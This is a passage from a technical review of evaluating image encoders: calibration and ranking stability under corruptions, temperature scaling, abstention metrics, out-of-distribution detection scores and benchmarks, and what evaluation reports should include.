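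Between clean images and cloud severity 3, $\tau$ was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for ECE. About 83 of the 120 pairs therefore kept their order on accuracy, but only about 64 did on ECE, close to the 60 expected by chance. The shifted ECE ranking agreed somewhat better with the clean accuracy ranking ($\tau = 0.27$) than with the clean ECE ranking. Under sensor noise, even the accuracy ranking was lost by severity 3 ($\tau = 0.05$).

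These figures are imprecise. If two rankings of 16 encoders were unrelated, $\tau$ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The 0.39 is therefore only just distinguishable from zero, and the difference between 0.39 and 0.07 is also uncertain. Lehmann and colleagues rely instead on agreement falling with severity under all three corruptions. That is reasonable, but the three results aren't independent because they share the same encoders and test images.

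Noise in the clean scores could also explain much of the low agreement on ECE. The encoders' clean ECEs ranged only from 0.020 to 0.064, and much of those values could come from the upward bias of ECE on such small test sets. A second clean test set might well rank the encoders differently. Under shift the differences are much larger, and the ECE rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agree well ($\tau$ = 0.72). The low agreement between clean and shifted rankings therefore doesn't prove that the encoders' true order changes that much, but a clean ECE from a small test set is still a poor guide to which encoder will be best calibrated under cloud.

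Reducing the number of training labels had a similar effect. Lehmann and colleagues trained probes on 1% and on 75% of the labelled data, and $\tau$ between the two was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.28 for ECE. On five segmentation datasets under sensor noise, the calibration ranking's agreement with the clean ranking fell to about 0.05 by severity 3, but the accuracy ranking held up little better.

Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the encoders, and fine-tuning could also change the rankings. Lin and colleagues found a $\tau$ of 0.56 between their medical encoders' overall reliability rankings before and after light fine-tuning. The top three encoders stayed the same, but the middle of the ranking changed.

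### Why earlier work found more agreement

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found a much closer link between clean and shifted performance. They tested 180 ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images and three natural shifts. If no other model beat a classifier on both accuracy and calibration on clean images, the same was usually true under the natural shifts. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, lost calibration more slowly than older families as corruption increased.

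Two years earlier, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found that better calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. They compared ways of estimating uncertainty with the same kind of network, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared different families of networks. Both results can be right, since two correction methods for one network may differ little on clean data but a lot under shift.

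Several differences could account for the disagreement between the 2021 and 2026 results.

The 2021 collection ranges from AlexNet to large vision transformers. Large differences in quality are more likely to persist under a shift than the small ones between Lehmann and colleagues' encoders.

**Measure of agreement.** Minderer and colleagues tracked the models that were best on accuracy and calibration jointly, while $\tau$ compares every pair of models on one score. Even in their data, the order within a family could reverse, because larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but their calibration held up better under strong corruption.

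The 2021 study used a much larger test set, which could reveal differences in ECE that a test on 1,000 images would be too small to detect.

**Training data.** Most of the 2021 models were trained or fine-tuned on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. The satellite probes used 2,600 to 24,800 labelled images. When Hekler and colleagues transferred their ImageNet models to medical images, ECE again rose as accuracy fell, even for the newer models. They suspect that extensive pre-training on similar images had made those models robust on ImageNet.

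The range of models and the size of the test probably matter most. Minderer and colleagues released their measurements, so someone could check this by computing $\tau$ only among models with nearly equal clean accuracy. The 2021 pattern may also be less reliable for newer models, since Hekler and colleagues found that the more accurate of these had higher clean ECE.

### Features that barely move

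Lehmann and colleagues propose that the satellite encoders stay overconfident because their features change too little when an image is corrupted. They measured the change with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold the features of a set of clean images, one row per image, and let $Y$ hold the features of the corrupted versions. After subtracting each feature's mean,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

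where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images keep the same positions relative to each other, even if the whole set rotates or changes scale.

The argument has three steps, each with a measurement:

1. The satellite encoders' features kept their arrangement better, with an average CKA of about 0.82 against 0.61 for the general encoders.
2. A probe computes its confidence from the features, so features that change little leave the confidence high. Among satellite encoders, the correlation between how far an image's features moved and the probe's confidence was about −0.07, against −0.17 for the general encoders.
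3. The result is more confident mistakes. About 14% of images with satellite encoders had features that moved more than the median, a confidence above 0.9 and a wrong label. For general encoders it was 6%.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Encoders with higher CKA also had larger increases in ECE in all 15 conditions, but only six of those correlations reached p < 0.05. The correlation of −0.17 is also weak, so confidence hardly responded to movement in either group. Panopticon had a high CKA of 0.79 but the fewest confident mistakes of any encoder, at 3%.

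The measurements also don't explain how features that barely move according to CKA can produce so many wrong labels. One possibility is that the class information lies in directions along which the features vary little, since these have little influence on CKA. Another is that a corruption moves every image's features by the same vector $d$. CKA would not change at all, because it subtracts the means, but the probe's score for each class $c$ would change by $w_c \cdot d$. A large enough $d$ could give most images the same wrong label with high confidence. The class information would still be there, and subtracting the shifted images' average features before applying the probe might let the probe use much of it. Lehmann and colleagues do not report this test.

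Differences in training could also matter. The general-purpose encoders often learned from blurred and recoloured images, while satellite encoders that reconstruct masked images mostly trained with crops and flips. Lehmann and colleagues consider this explanation hard to rule out. They rule out a lack of cloudy images in satellite training sets as the full explanation, because the gap also appears under blur and noise. The groups also differ in architecture and size, so isolating the cause would require training matched encoders on different images.

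### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, changed the average ECE at cloud severity 3 from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general ones. Its effects on individual encoders were larger and went in opposite directions. It lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, by 0.066 and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069, although the two had almost equal clean ECEs. Prithvi was probably overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny underconfident, so scaling would have lowered Prithvi's confidence and raised Swin-Tiny's. This would also explain why Swin-Tiny had the highest clean ECE but the lowest ECE under moderate cloud.

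Hekler and colleagues found the same problem with EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of the shift.

Under cloud at severity 5, temperature scaling still improved log loss by an average of 0.31 across the 16 encoders, but almost all of that came from Prithvi. Without Prithvi, the average improvement was about 0.01.

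An ensemble averages the probabilities of several classifiers. Lehmann and colleagues trained five probes on each encoder's features, which lowered ECE at cloud severity 3 for 11 of the 15 learned encoders. The average reduction was only 0.024, against an average ECE of about 0.33. All five probes receive the same features from the frozen encoder, so they probably share most of their mistakes.

Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten complete networks, which share no weights. Across 80 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these ensembles were the best calibrated method under strong shifts, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help. Two methods that modelled uncertainty only in the last layer did worse on shifted images than an ordinary network. The 2026 result is therefore evidence against ensembles of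 probes, but it is little evidence about ensembles of whole encoders.

A Gaussian-process probe learns a distribution over possible functions from features to classes, so its uncertainty comes from the model itself. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but it tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. It was also hard to fit, and Lehmann and colleagues had to change its kernel to get stable results. A probe that is less confident about everything could produce the same trade-off. Comparing the Gaussian-process probe with a linear probe whose temperature gives the same clean ECE would show whether the Gaussian process helps beyond lowering confidence. In Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 study, a last-layer Gaussian process did no better than the other last-layer methods.

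**Unrelated images in the calibration set.** Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested remedies for miscalibration on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and locations. For a single model, the most consistent remedy was to fit the temperature on clean images plus about a tenth as many texture photographs unrelated to the task. Plain temperature scaling with these added images did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts.

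A plausible reason is that a classifier should be unsure about pictures outside its classes, so including them raises the temperature and lowers confidence on everything. That would also explain why calibration on clean data often got worse. An evaluator should decide in advance how much clean calibration they are willing to give up.

Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned four general encoders, two self-supervised (DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder) and two trained on captions. On average, the fine-tuned encoders were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. The averages don't show whether the self-supervised encoders did better than the others. The best results overall came from ensembles of three fine-tuned models, with a temperature fitted to each model before averaging. Adding texture images often made these ensembles worse, so the two shouldn't be combined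 by default.

### Abstaining under shift

A user could tolerate poor calibration by discarding the least confident predictions, provided that mistakes still received lower confidence than correct labels. Lehmann and colleagues found that dropping the least confident 10% raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the shift became more severe and turned slightly negative for a few encoders.

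Part of that decline comes from the lower accuracy itself. Dropping a tenth of the predictions can raise accuracy $a$ to at most $a/0.9$, even if every dropped prediction is wrong. The largest possible gain is about 9 points at the clean accuracy of 0.84, but less than 2 at the 0.15 accuracy under the heaviest cloud.

Their other measure averages the error rate over all possible shares of predictions kept, rather than using a single cut-off, then subtracts the average a perfect ranking would achieve, so zero is best. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. Under motion blur, where accuracy never fell below 0.47, it rose from 0.045 at the mildest severity to 0.148 at the strongest. The blur result is more convincing evidence that the ranking itself got worse, because the classifiers still had many correct predictions to separate from the wrong ones.

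## Testing whether confidence identifies errors and outliers

Lehmann and colleagues' satellite classifiers gained nothing from abstaining once the cloud was thick enough. Abstention helps only if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, which calibration doesn't measure. Squaring every confidence value would damage a classifier's calibration without changing how its images rank by confidence, so an evaluator has to test the ranking separately.

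The usual test is the AUROC for right against wrong answers. It is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A from the calibration example gave 475 of its 900 correct labels a confidence of 0.95 and the other 425 a confidence of 0.85. Of its 100 wrong labels, 25 had a confidence of 0.95 and 75 had 0.85. Its AUROC is therefore

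$$0.528 \times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.528 \times 0.25 + 0.472 \times 0.75) \approx 0.64$$

Models B and C each assigned the same confidence to all 1,000 images, so every comparison is a tie and both have an AUROC of 0.5, although B's ECE is 0.09 and C's is zero.

Temperature scaling is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking of images by confidence when there are two classes. Suppose one image has raw scores of 2, 1 and −10 for three classes, and another has 2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses. An evaluator who applies temperature scaling should therefore recompute the AUROC.

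### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of predictions that an abstaining classifier keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. Sort the $n$ predictions from most to least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. The risk after keeping $k$ predictions, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), are

$$r_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

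Lower values are better. The table also includes a model D, which is right 95% of the time and gives every image the same confidence. Ties are broken at random.

| Model | AUROC, right against wrong | Accuracy at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 90% | 91.3% | 95% | 0.065 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.100 |
| D | 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.050 |

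D has the best AURC even though its confidence is useless for finding errors, because AURC also depends on accuracy. AURC is therefore suitable for choosing a finished classifier, but judging the quality of the confidence also requires AUROC. Accuracy at a fixed coverage is the easiest score to apply. For example, a clinic whose doctors can review a fifth of all scans should compare models by their accuracy at 80% coverage.

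AURC heavily weights mistakes on the most confident predictions. Among 1,000 predictions, a mistake on the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to AURC as a mistake on the 500th. A newer score, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted mistakes by all $n$ predictions instead of the $k$ accepted ones, which reduces that ratio to about 2. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses both scores.

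### Correct predictions that fall below the threshold

A deployed classifier often accepts only predictions whose confidence reaches a single threshold, chosen on clean images. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a change in the image lowers the confidence in a correct label from 0.9 to 0.6. The label is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but the classifier now abstains. Wei and colleagues call this lost acceptance, and their September 2026 study examines when an evaluator can detect it.

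Their example has two images of the same class. On the clean versions, the classifier labels both correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. On the altered versions, one prediction is correct with a confidence of 0.6 and the other is wrong with a confidence of 0.8. If the evaluator saved the two sets of predictions without recording which image each belongs to, there are two possibilities:

| Image with clean confidence 0.9 becomes | Image with clean confidence 0.6 becomes | What happened to the accepted correct label |
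|---|---|---|
| Correct at 0.6 | Wrong at 0.8 | It stayed correct but lost acceptance |
| Wrong at 0.8 | Correct at 0.6 | It became an accepted error |

In both cases, one image stays correctly classified and the other becomes misclassified, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. We can't tell from these totals how much acceptance the classifier lost.

Wei and colleagues also prove that an evaluator who has both unmatched sets of predictions, and knows how many images in each class were correct both times, can determine the smallest and largest possible loss of acceptance. Knowing how many wrong answers stayed the same or changed can't narrow this range, because lost acceptance involves only pairs in which both predictions are correct, and swapping correct predictions among themselves changes none of the counts.

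Lost acceptance is the share of images that a classifier accepts when clean and still labels correctly when altered, but then abstains on. Across the 44 classifiers, some of them self-supervised, knowing how many images were labelled correctly both clean and altered narrowed the possible range of lost acceptance by 14% to 31% on average, depending on the type of alteration. For example, a large masked autoencoder was tested on 500 images under one print condition, with a threshold set to accept about 80% of clean images. Without matching predictions by image, lost acceptance could be anywhere from 17.8% to 26.2%. Knowing how many images were correct both times narrowed this to between 19.0% and 26.0%. The true figure was 23.2%, meaning the classifier would have abstained on 116 such images. Only three images went from accepted and correct to accepted and wrong.

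An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by saving each image's label and confidence under every condition. Comparing the same images across conditions also makes the measured change in accuracy more precise. In this study, this pairing reduced the variance of that change to about a third of its unpaired value for synthetic corruptions, 55% for screen recaptures and 87% for prints.

Saved predictions also help identify which images will fail later. The average probability of the correct class under synthetic corruptions beat clean confidence on mild recaptures, but it was close to chance on the harshest prints, with an AUROC of 0.51. Its advantage also depends on using each image's own score. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for mild screen recaptures and from about 0.80 to 0.58 for mild prints.

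### Metrics for outliers

The AUROC for outlier detection doesn't depend on how common outliers are, which makes it easy to compare across test sets, but it is a poor guide to how well a detector will work in practice.

Suppose the anomaly scores of known images and outliers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the AUROC is 95%. If the threshold wrongly flags 5% of known images, the detector catches about 75% of outliers. The table shows what this means for 10,000 images:

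| Outliers among the images | Outliers flagged | Known images flagged | Share of flags that are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,760 | 250 | 94% |
| 100 | 75 | 495 | 13% |
| 10 | about 8 | 500 | 1.5% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images are outliers, and the detector flags a share $D$ of the outliers and a share $F$ of the known images, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

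The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all levels of recall, which is the share of outliers caught. A random detector's score equals the share of outliers in the test set, so a score of 50% is no better than chance on a balanced set but good on one with 1% outliers. Benchmarks often have a far higher share of outliers than a real system would receive, so evaluators should recompute precision for the share they expect.

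The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) has two definitions that papers rarely distinguish. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and measured the share of known images wrongly flagged. Many newer papers set it to keep 95% of known images and measure the share of outliers accepted as known. If scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for known images and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for outliers, the older definition gives 90% and the newer one 43%. The rest of this section uses the newer definition.

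### Near outliers, far outliers and shifted images

Outlier test sets usually come from a different source than the known images, so the two differ in more than their classes. A detector could score well by relying on differences in camera or image quality. It would then also reject shifted images of known classes, such as an ape in fog. To check for this, evaluators should test the detector separately on such images and report the share it rejects.

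*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its outliers from the ImageNet validation set itself, so they come from the same source as the ordinary test images. Some photographs in that set have wrong labels. One labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not an ImageNet class. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without a class. Two annotators reviewed each of these using a model's description, reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes.

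Many of the other candidates were not outliers. The earlier project had marked 474 images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but 197 of them contained an object from one. A test that used the old labels would penalize a detector for correctly accepting those images.

The 655 outliers are hard to detect because they had already passed as ImageNet photographs. Even with the best of 21 detection scores chosen for each set, the classifier EVA02-L had an FPR95 3.8 times as high on them as on NINCO, an earlier set of hand-checked near outliers.

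Whether an outlier is near or far also depends on the known classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier group outlier sets by their distance from the known images in CLIP's feature space. House numbers are at a middle distance when the known images come from CIFAR-10, but far away when they come from TinyImageNet. Reporting each group separately is better, because an average over many far outliers and a few near ones mostly reflects the far ones, which are easier to detect.

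### Detection scores

A detector combines an encoder with a rule that turns its output into an anomaly score. Besides the highest class probability and the nearest-neighbour distance, a common rule is the Mahalanobis distance. It is the distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. For features $z$, class average $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

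$$d_c(z) = (z - \mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu_c)$$

A relative version subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, computed with their overall covariance. This reduces the influence of unusual features that don't help identify an image's class.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 outlier-detection scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks, using eight outlier sets. The networks were all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, including contrastive pre-training followed by a supervised classification layer. The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between network and score accounted for 21%, far more than either one alone, so a ranking of encoders under one score may not hold under another.

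The score that best detects outliers can be useless for detecting errors. The table gives AUROCs for three of the scores. GRAM compares statistics from many layers of the network with their values on training images.

| Score | Correct against wrong predictions, known classes only | Correctly labelled known images against outliers | Wrongly labelled known images against outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
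| Highest class probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM finds errors no better than chance, but it separates outliers from known images equally well whether or not the classifier labelled the known images correctly. The classifier's highest probability is the best score for finding errors, but it often fails to separate difficult known images from outliers. A system that has to detect both errors and outliers may need two scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple probability scores were best at detecting errors, for both convolutional networks and transformers, while the best outlier scores varied with the architecture and the type of outlier.

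Clean accuracy predicted outlier detection poorly in Krumpl and colleagues' study. Among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is close to no relationship, although they describe the overall pattern as a rise followed by a fall. Most of the less accurate networks were trained adversarially, so the rise may partly reflect that method.

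The cleanest comparison tests every encoder with the same set of scores and reports all the results. If only one score per encoder will be used, the evaluator should choose it on a separate set of outliers. Picking the best of 21 scores on the test set makes every encoder look better than it would in use, especially encoders whose results vary widely between scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier selected scores without using any outliers. They measured how tightly a classifier's training features cluster by class, then trained a model on one architecture to predict a shortlist of good scores from those measurements. On a different architecture, the performance gap between the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single score.

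### Contrastive detectors

Early self-supervised detectors trained a new encoder on each set of known images. After the rotation-based detector of 2019, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) adapted SimCLR's training in *CSI*. CSI also pushes an image's features away from those of its own rotated copies, so the encoder learns to separate known images from altered versions. Its basic anomaly score is the similarity to the closest training image multiplied by the length of the feature vector. On the CIFAR-10 test in which one class is known and the other nine are outliers, CSI reached an average AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the 2019 detector.

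Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) used a simpler method in *SSD*. They trained an encoder contrastively on unlabelled known images and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance. This method matched detectors trained with class labels in some tests and beat them in others, which suggested that good features matter more than labels for this task.

### Features from DINO-type encoders

Most recent work scores the frozen features of a large released encoder. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six ViT-B encoders, with ImageNet as the known data. It used only a nearest-neighbour score for DINO, DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder, but reported the best of four scores for the three encoders trained on captions.

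DINOv2 was the best at detecting outliers. On four standard outlier sets, its average FPR95 was about 29%, against 54% for SigCLIP, a caption-trained encoder. On two sets designed to be harder, the figures were 8.9% and 77.2%. The choice of scores favoured the caption-trained encoders, so it can't explain DINOv2's lead. The masked autoencoder and the original DINO might have done better under other scores.

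Zhao and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lead to its training, which combines matching views of an image with predicting masked parts and so preserves fine detail. The training data may also contribute, because the 142 million pre-training images probably include many of the objects that count as outliers here, and DINOv2 may have already learned to tell them apart. The result is still useful to someone whose outliers are everyday objects, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four standard sets, so results for a frozen encoder may not hold after fine-tuning.

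A detector can also work without labels for the known images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits a single Mahalanobis distance to frozen DINOv3 features. The average AUROC over nine tasks was 98.4% for the small encoder, 99.0% for the base one and 99.4% for the large one. A detector based on an image generator averaged 74.2% and needed 350 network evaluations per image instead of one. The base encoder scored at least 99% on eight of the nine tasks, so the remaining task compares the encoders better than the average does. On that task they scored 86.4%, 92.3% and 97.0%, from smallest to largest.

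Some scores require class probabilities, so they need a trained classifier. For this reason, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) compares only methods that don't need a linear classifier when it tests DINO features. Evaluators who include probability-based scores should first train the same linear probe on every encoder.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested whether confidence identifies outliers for DINOv2 and DINOv3, using their mislabelled ImageNet photographs. They measured FPR95, the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of known images. The largest DINOv3 model, with 7 billion parameters, had the best FPR95 of the eight image classifiers, at 64.4%, and a ResNet-50 had the worst, at 80.2%. At the 95% threshold, the DINOv3 classifier would catch about 233 of the 655 outliers and wrongly flag about 2,400 of the 48,365 known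 images, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

The 15.8-point gap between DINOv3 and the ResNet-50 is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error with 655 outliers is about 2.4 points if the errors are independent. The two models differ in architecture, size and pre-training, and any of these could be the cause.

Clean accuracy predicted little in Krumpl and colleagues' study, but it predicts much more in some other uses. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) tests how well encoders detect defects in manufactured objects. The encoders' linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet explained 91% of the variance in their detection performance. The encoders ranged from a masked autoencoder with 68.0% accuracy to DINOv3, so the relation may be much weaker among encoders with similar accuracy.

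### Density estimates from joint-embedding models

Joint-embedding models, which broadly defined include DINOv2 and SimCLR, learn by predicting the features of one view of an image from another view. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that such models also learn how common each kind of image is in their training data, even though they never generate images.

Their argument is easiest to follow with one input and one output. Suppose an encoder $f$ spreads the training data evenly over its output range. Then $f$ must be steep where the data are dense, to stretch them apart. If $p(x)$ is the density of the data, the density of the output is $p(x)/|f'(x)|$. This is constant only if $|f'(x)|$ is proportional to $p(x)$, so the slope gives the data density up to a constant factor.

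An image encoder has many inputs and outputs, and the Jacobian matrix $J_f(x)$, which holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value, takes the place of the slope. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how much the encoder stretches small changes in different directions. The proposed density estimate, JEPA-SCORE, is

$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k\big(J_f(x)\big)$$

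The proof assumes that the training loss has reached its minimum and that the features follow a normal distribution, which spreads them almost evenly over a sphere when there are many features. Real encoders meet these conditions only approximately. On artificial data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log density was between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. On real images, Balestriero and colleagues found that handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies tended to score lower than ImageNet photographs, except with an encoder pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

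This is promising for outlier detection, but Balestriero and colleagues give no AUROC or FPR95, and digits and galaxies are very far outliers. The score also measures how common an image is in the pre-training data, not whether it belongs to a known class. In their bird examples, flying birds received high scores and seated birds of the same class received low ones. A common object outside the known classes could score higher than either.

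The score also takes a lot of computation. For a base-size transformer with 768 features and a 224×224-pixel colour image, the Jacobian has 768 rows and 150,528 columns. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) calls the score impractical to use directly in procedures that need it many times. A fair test would compare the score with nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores from the same encoder, on near outliers, and report the computing time.

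### Uncertainty attached to the representation

The scores above depend on a readout or on a set of known images. A model could instead output an uncertainty value with each feature vector, and users could use that value on new tasks.

Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) built the *URL* benchmark to test uncertainty estimates on new datasets. It compares eleven uncertainty estimators, all pre-trained on ImageNet, on eight other datasets. For each test image, the benchmark finds the other image with the most similar features and checks whether the two share a class. It then computes the AUROC for predicting mismatches from the uncertainty value. The same test is used for classification errors, but this version needs no readout, so it works for classes the encoder has never been trained to label. The encoder also determines how many mismatches there are and how hard they are to predict,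 so the AUROC is best reported with the share of correct matches.

Methods that estimated the uncertainty of the representation or directly predicted the model's loss did better than methods based on ImageNet class probabilities. Kirchhof and colleagues still concluded that getting uncertainty estimates to transfer well to new data remained an open problem.

A follow-up, *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024), used the much larger ImageNet-21k to train a small module that predicts a classifier's loss from its features. Training the module doesn't change the encoder, so the features stay as good as before. The module's estimates carried over to datasets it hadn't been trained on. They mostly captured ambiguity in the image, such as blur or a cropped object, rather than unfamiliarity, so they are probably better suited to finding errors than outliers.

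In *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether one model's features can predict another model's mistakes. They ranked the ImageNet validation images by relative Mahalanobis distance in the feature spaces of several encoders and measured the errors of a separately trained ResNet-34. The ResNet-34 misclassified close to 90% of the 500 images that CLIP's features ranked as hardest. A masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet without labels gave a better ranking than a transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21k with labels.

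Cui and colleagues measure an image's distance to the average of its labelled class, so the method needs the label. They use it to help find difficult or mislabelled training images, but a classifier in use would have to rely on its predicted class instead. The ranking would then probably be worse on confident mistakes, because an image that resembles the wrong class lies close to that class's average.

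## Reporting the results

Other people can only use a careful evaluation if the report includes the numbers they need, and many reports omit them. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on satellite-image encoders for calibration results. They found no ECE, no Brier score and no reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. In these papers, the word "calibration" almost always refers to adjusting a satellite's sensor. One paper's section on "uncertainty estimation" gives only confidence intervals for its accuracy scores.

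The shared benchmarks have the same gap. Two common collections of satellite tasks, GEO-Bench and PANGAEA, don't cover calibration, and two benchmarks designed to test robustness, REOBench and EarthShift, report only accuracy.

Even accuracy figures can conflict between papers. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited the same 152 papers for cases in which at least two papers reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark with the same type of readout. The first version listed 301 such cases, and the scores differed by at least 10 points in 46 of them. A revised version lists 252 cases, 18 of them with differences that large. Language models extracted the numbers and people checked only some of them, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

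Most matched results agree closely, with a median gap of 0.1 points in the revision, but a reader can't tell which ones to trust. The largest gap in the first version was in Scale-MAE's linear-probe accuracy on a set of aerial scenes, which two papers reported as 33.0% and 89.6%. Both papers used the same released checkpoint, and neither described how it fitted the probe.

### Recent self-supervised releases

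The two audits share two authors and cover only satellite models. General-purpose releases do better on shifted accuracy but have the same gap in calibration.

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues report linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and six shifted or harder sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. Their classification results don't include a calibration or outlier score. *Franca* (2025), which describes a family of encoders with public training data and code, covers four of these six sets and adds AUROC on five outlier sets, but its classification and robustness results don't include a calibration score either.

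Two papers on newer training methods use similar tests. *VISReg* (2026) lists linear probing, transfer to new datasets and domain shift as the three key aspects of evaluating a self-supervised encoder, leaving out calibration. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports ImageNet accuracy and transfer with a frozen encoder for its larger models.

The Franca and DINOv3 reports both test the largest Franca and DINOv2 models, and their numbers differ a lot:

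| Linear-probe accuracy | Franca, in its own report | Franca, in the DINOv3 report | DINOv2, in the Franca report | DINOv2, in the DINOv3 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0% | 84.8% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 75.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.6% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 75.6% | 56.5% | 75.9% | 81.7% |

On ImageNet-A, Franca is 0.3 points behind DINOv2 in one report and 25.2 points behind in the other. Its clean accuracy differs by only 1.2 points between the reports, so comparing clean scores would barely reveal the discrepancy. Siméoni and colleagues enlarged the images to 1,024 patches each, and a different resolution in the Franca report could explain part of the discrepancy. The probe settings or checkpoint version may also differ.

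### A minimum report

The following items would let a reader check most claims about robustness and uncertainty. An adversarial test is worth adding if someone might attack the system.

1. The exact encoder checkpoint, input resolution, readout and tuning rule. Resolution alone can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet with corrected labels, Siméoni and colleagues' large supervised ConvNeXt beat the DINOv3 version by 89.6% to 88.9% at 256 pixels and lost by 88.1% to 89.4% at 512. On ImageNet-R, the DINOv3 version's lead grew from 22.9 to 35.8 points. Corley and colleagues also recommend marking each baseline score as copied from another paper or rerun.

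2. Clean accuracy with a confidence interval, on images that played no part in tuning. Siméoni and colleagues chose their probe settings on the ImageNet validation set and also report it as clean accuracy. With 50,000 images the bias is probably small, but on a test set of 1,000 it might not be.

3. Accuracy on each shift, as a plain percentage. The small DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders score 87.3% and 87.0% on ImageNet with corrected labels. DINOv3 leads by 6.4 points on ImageNet-R and 3.1 on ObjectNet, and an average would hide that difference.

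4. An accuracy-adjusted measure, with its formula. For object detection, Siméoni and colleagues report an "effective robustness" of 36.8. The values for all four detectors that have one match the shifted score minus 0.45 times the clean score, to within 0.1. Ponnock used the same name for a ratio, so the name alone isn't enough.

5. ECE with its bin rule, the signed gap and a proper score, all before and after temperature scaling. ECE can fall while a classifier gets worse, and a proper score usually exposes this.

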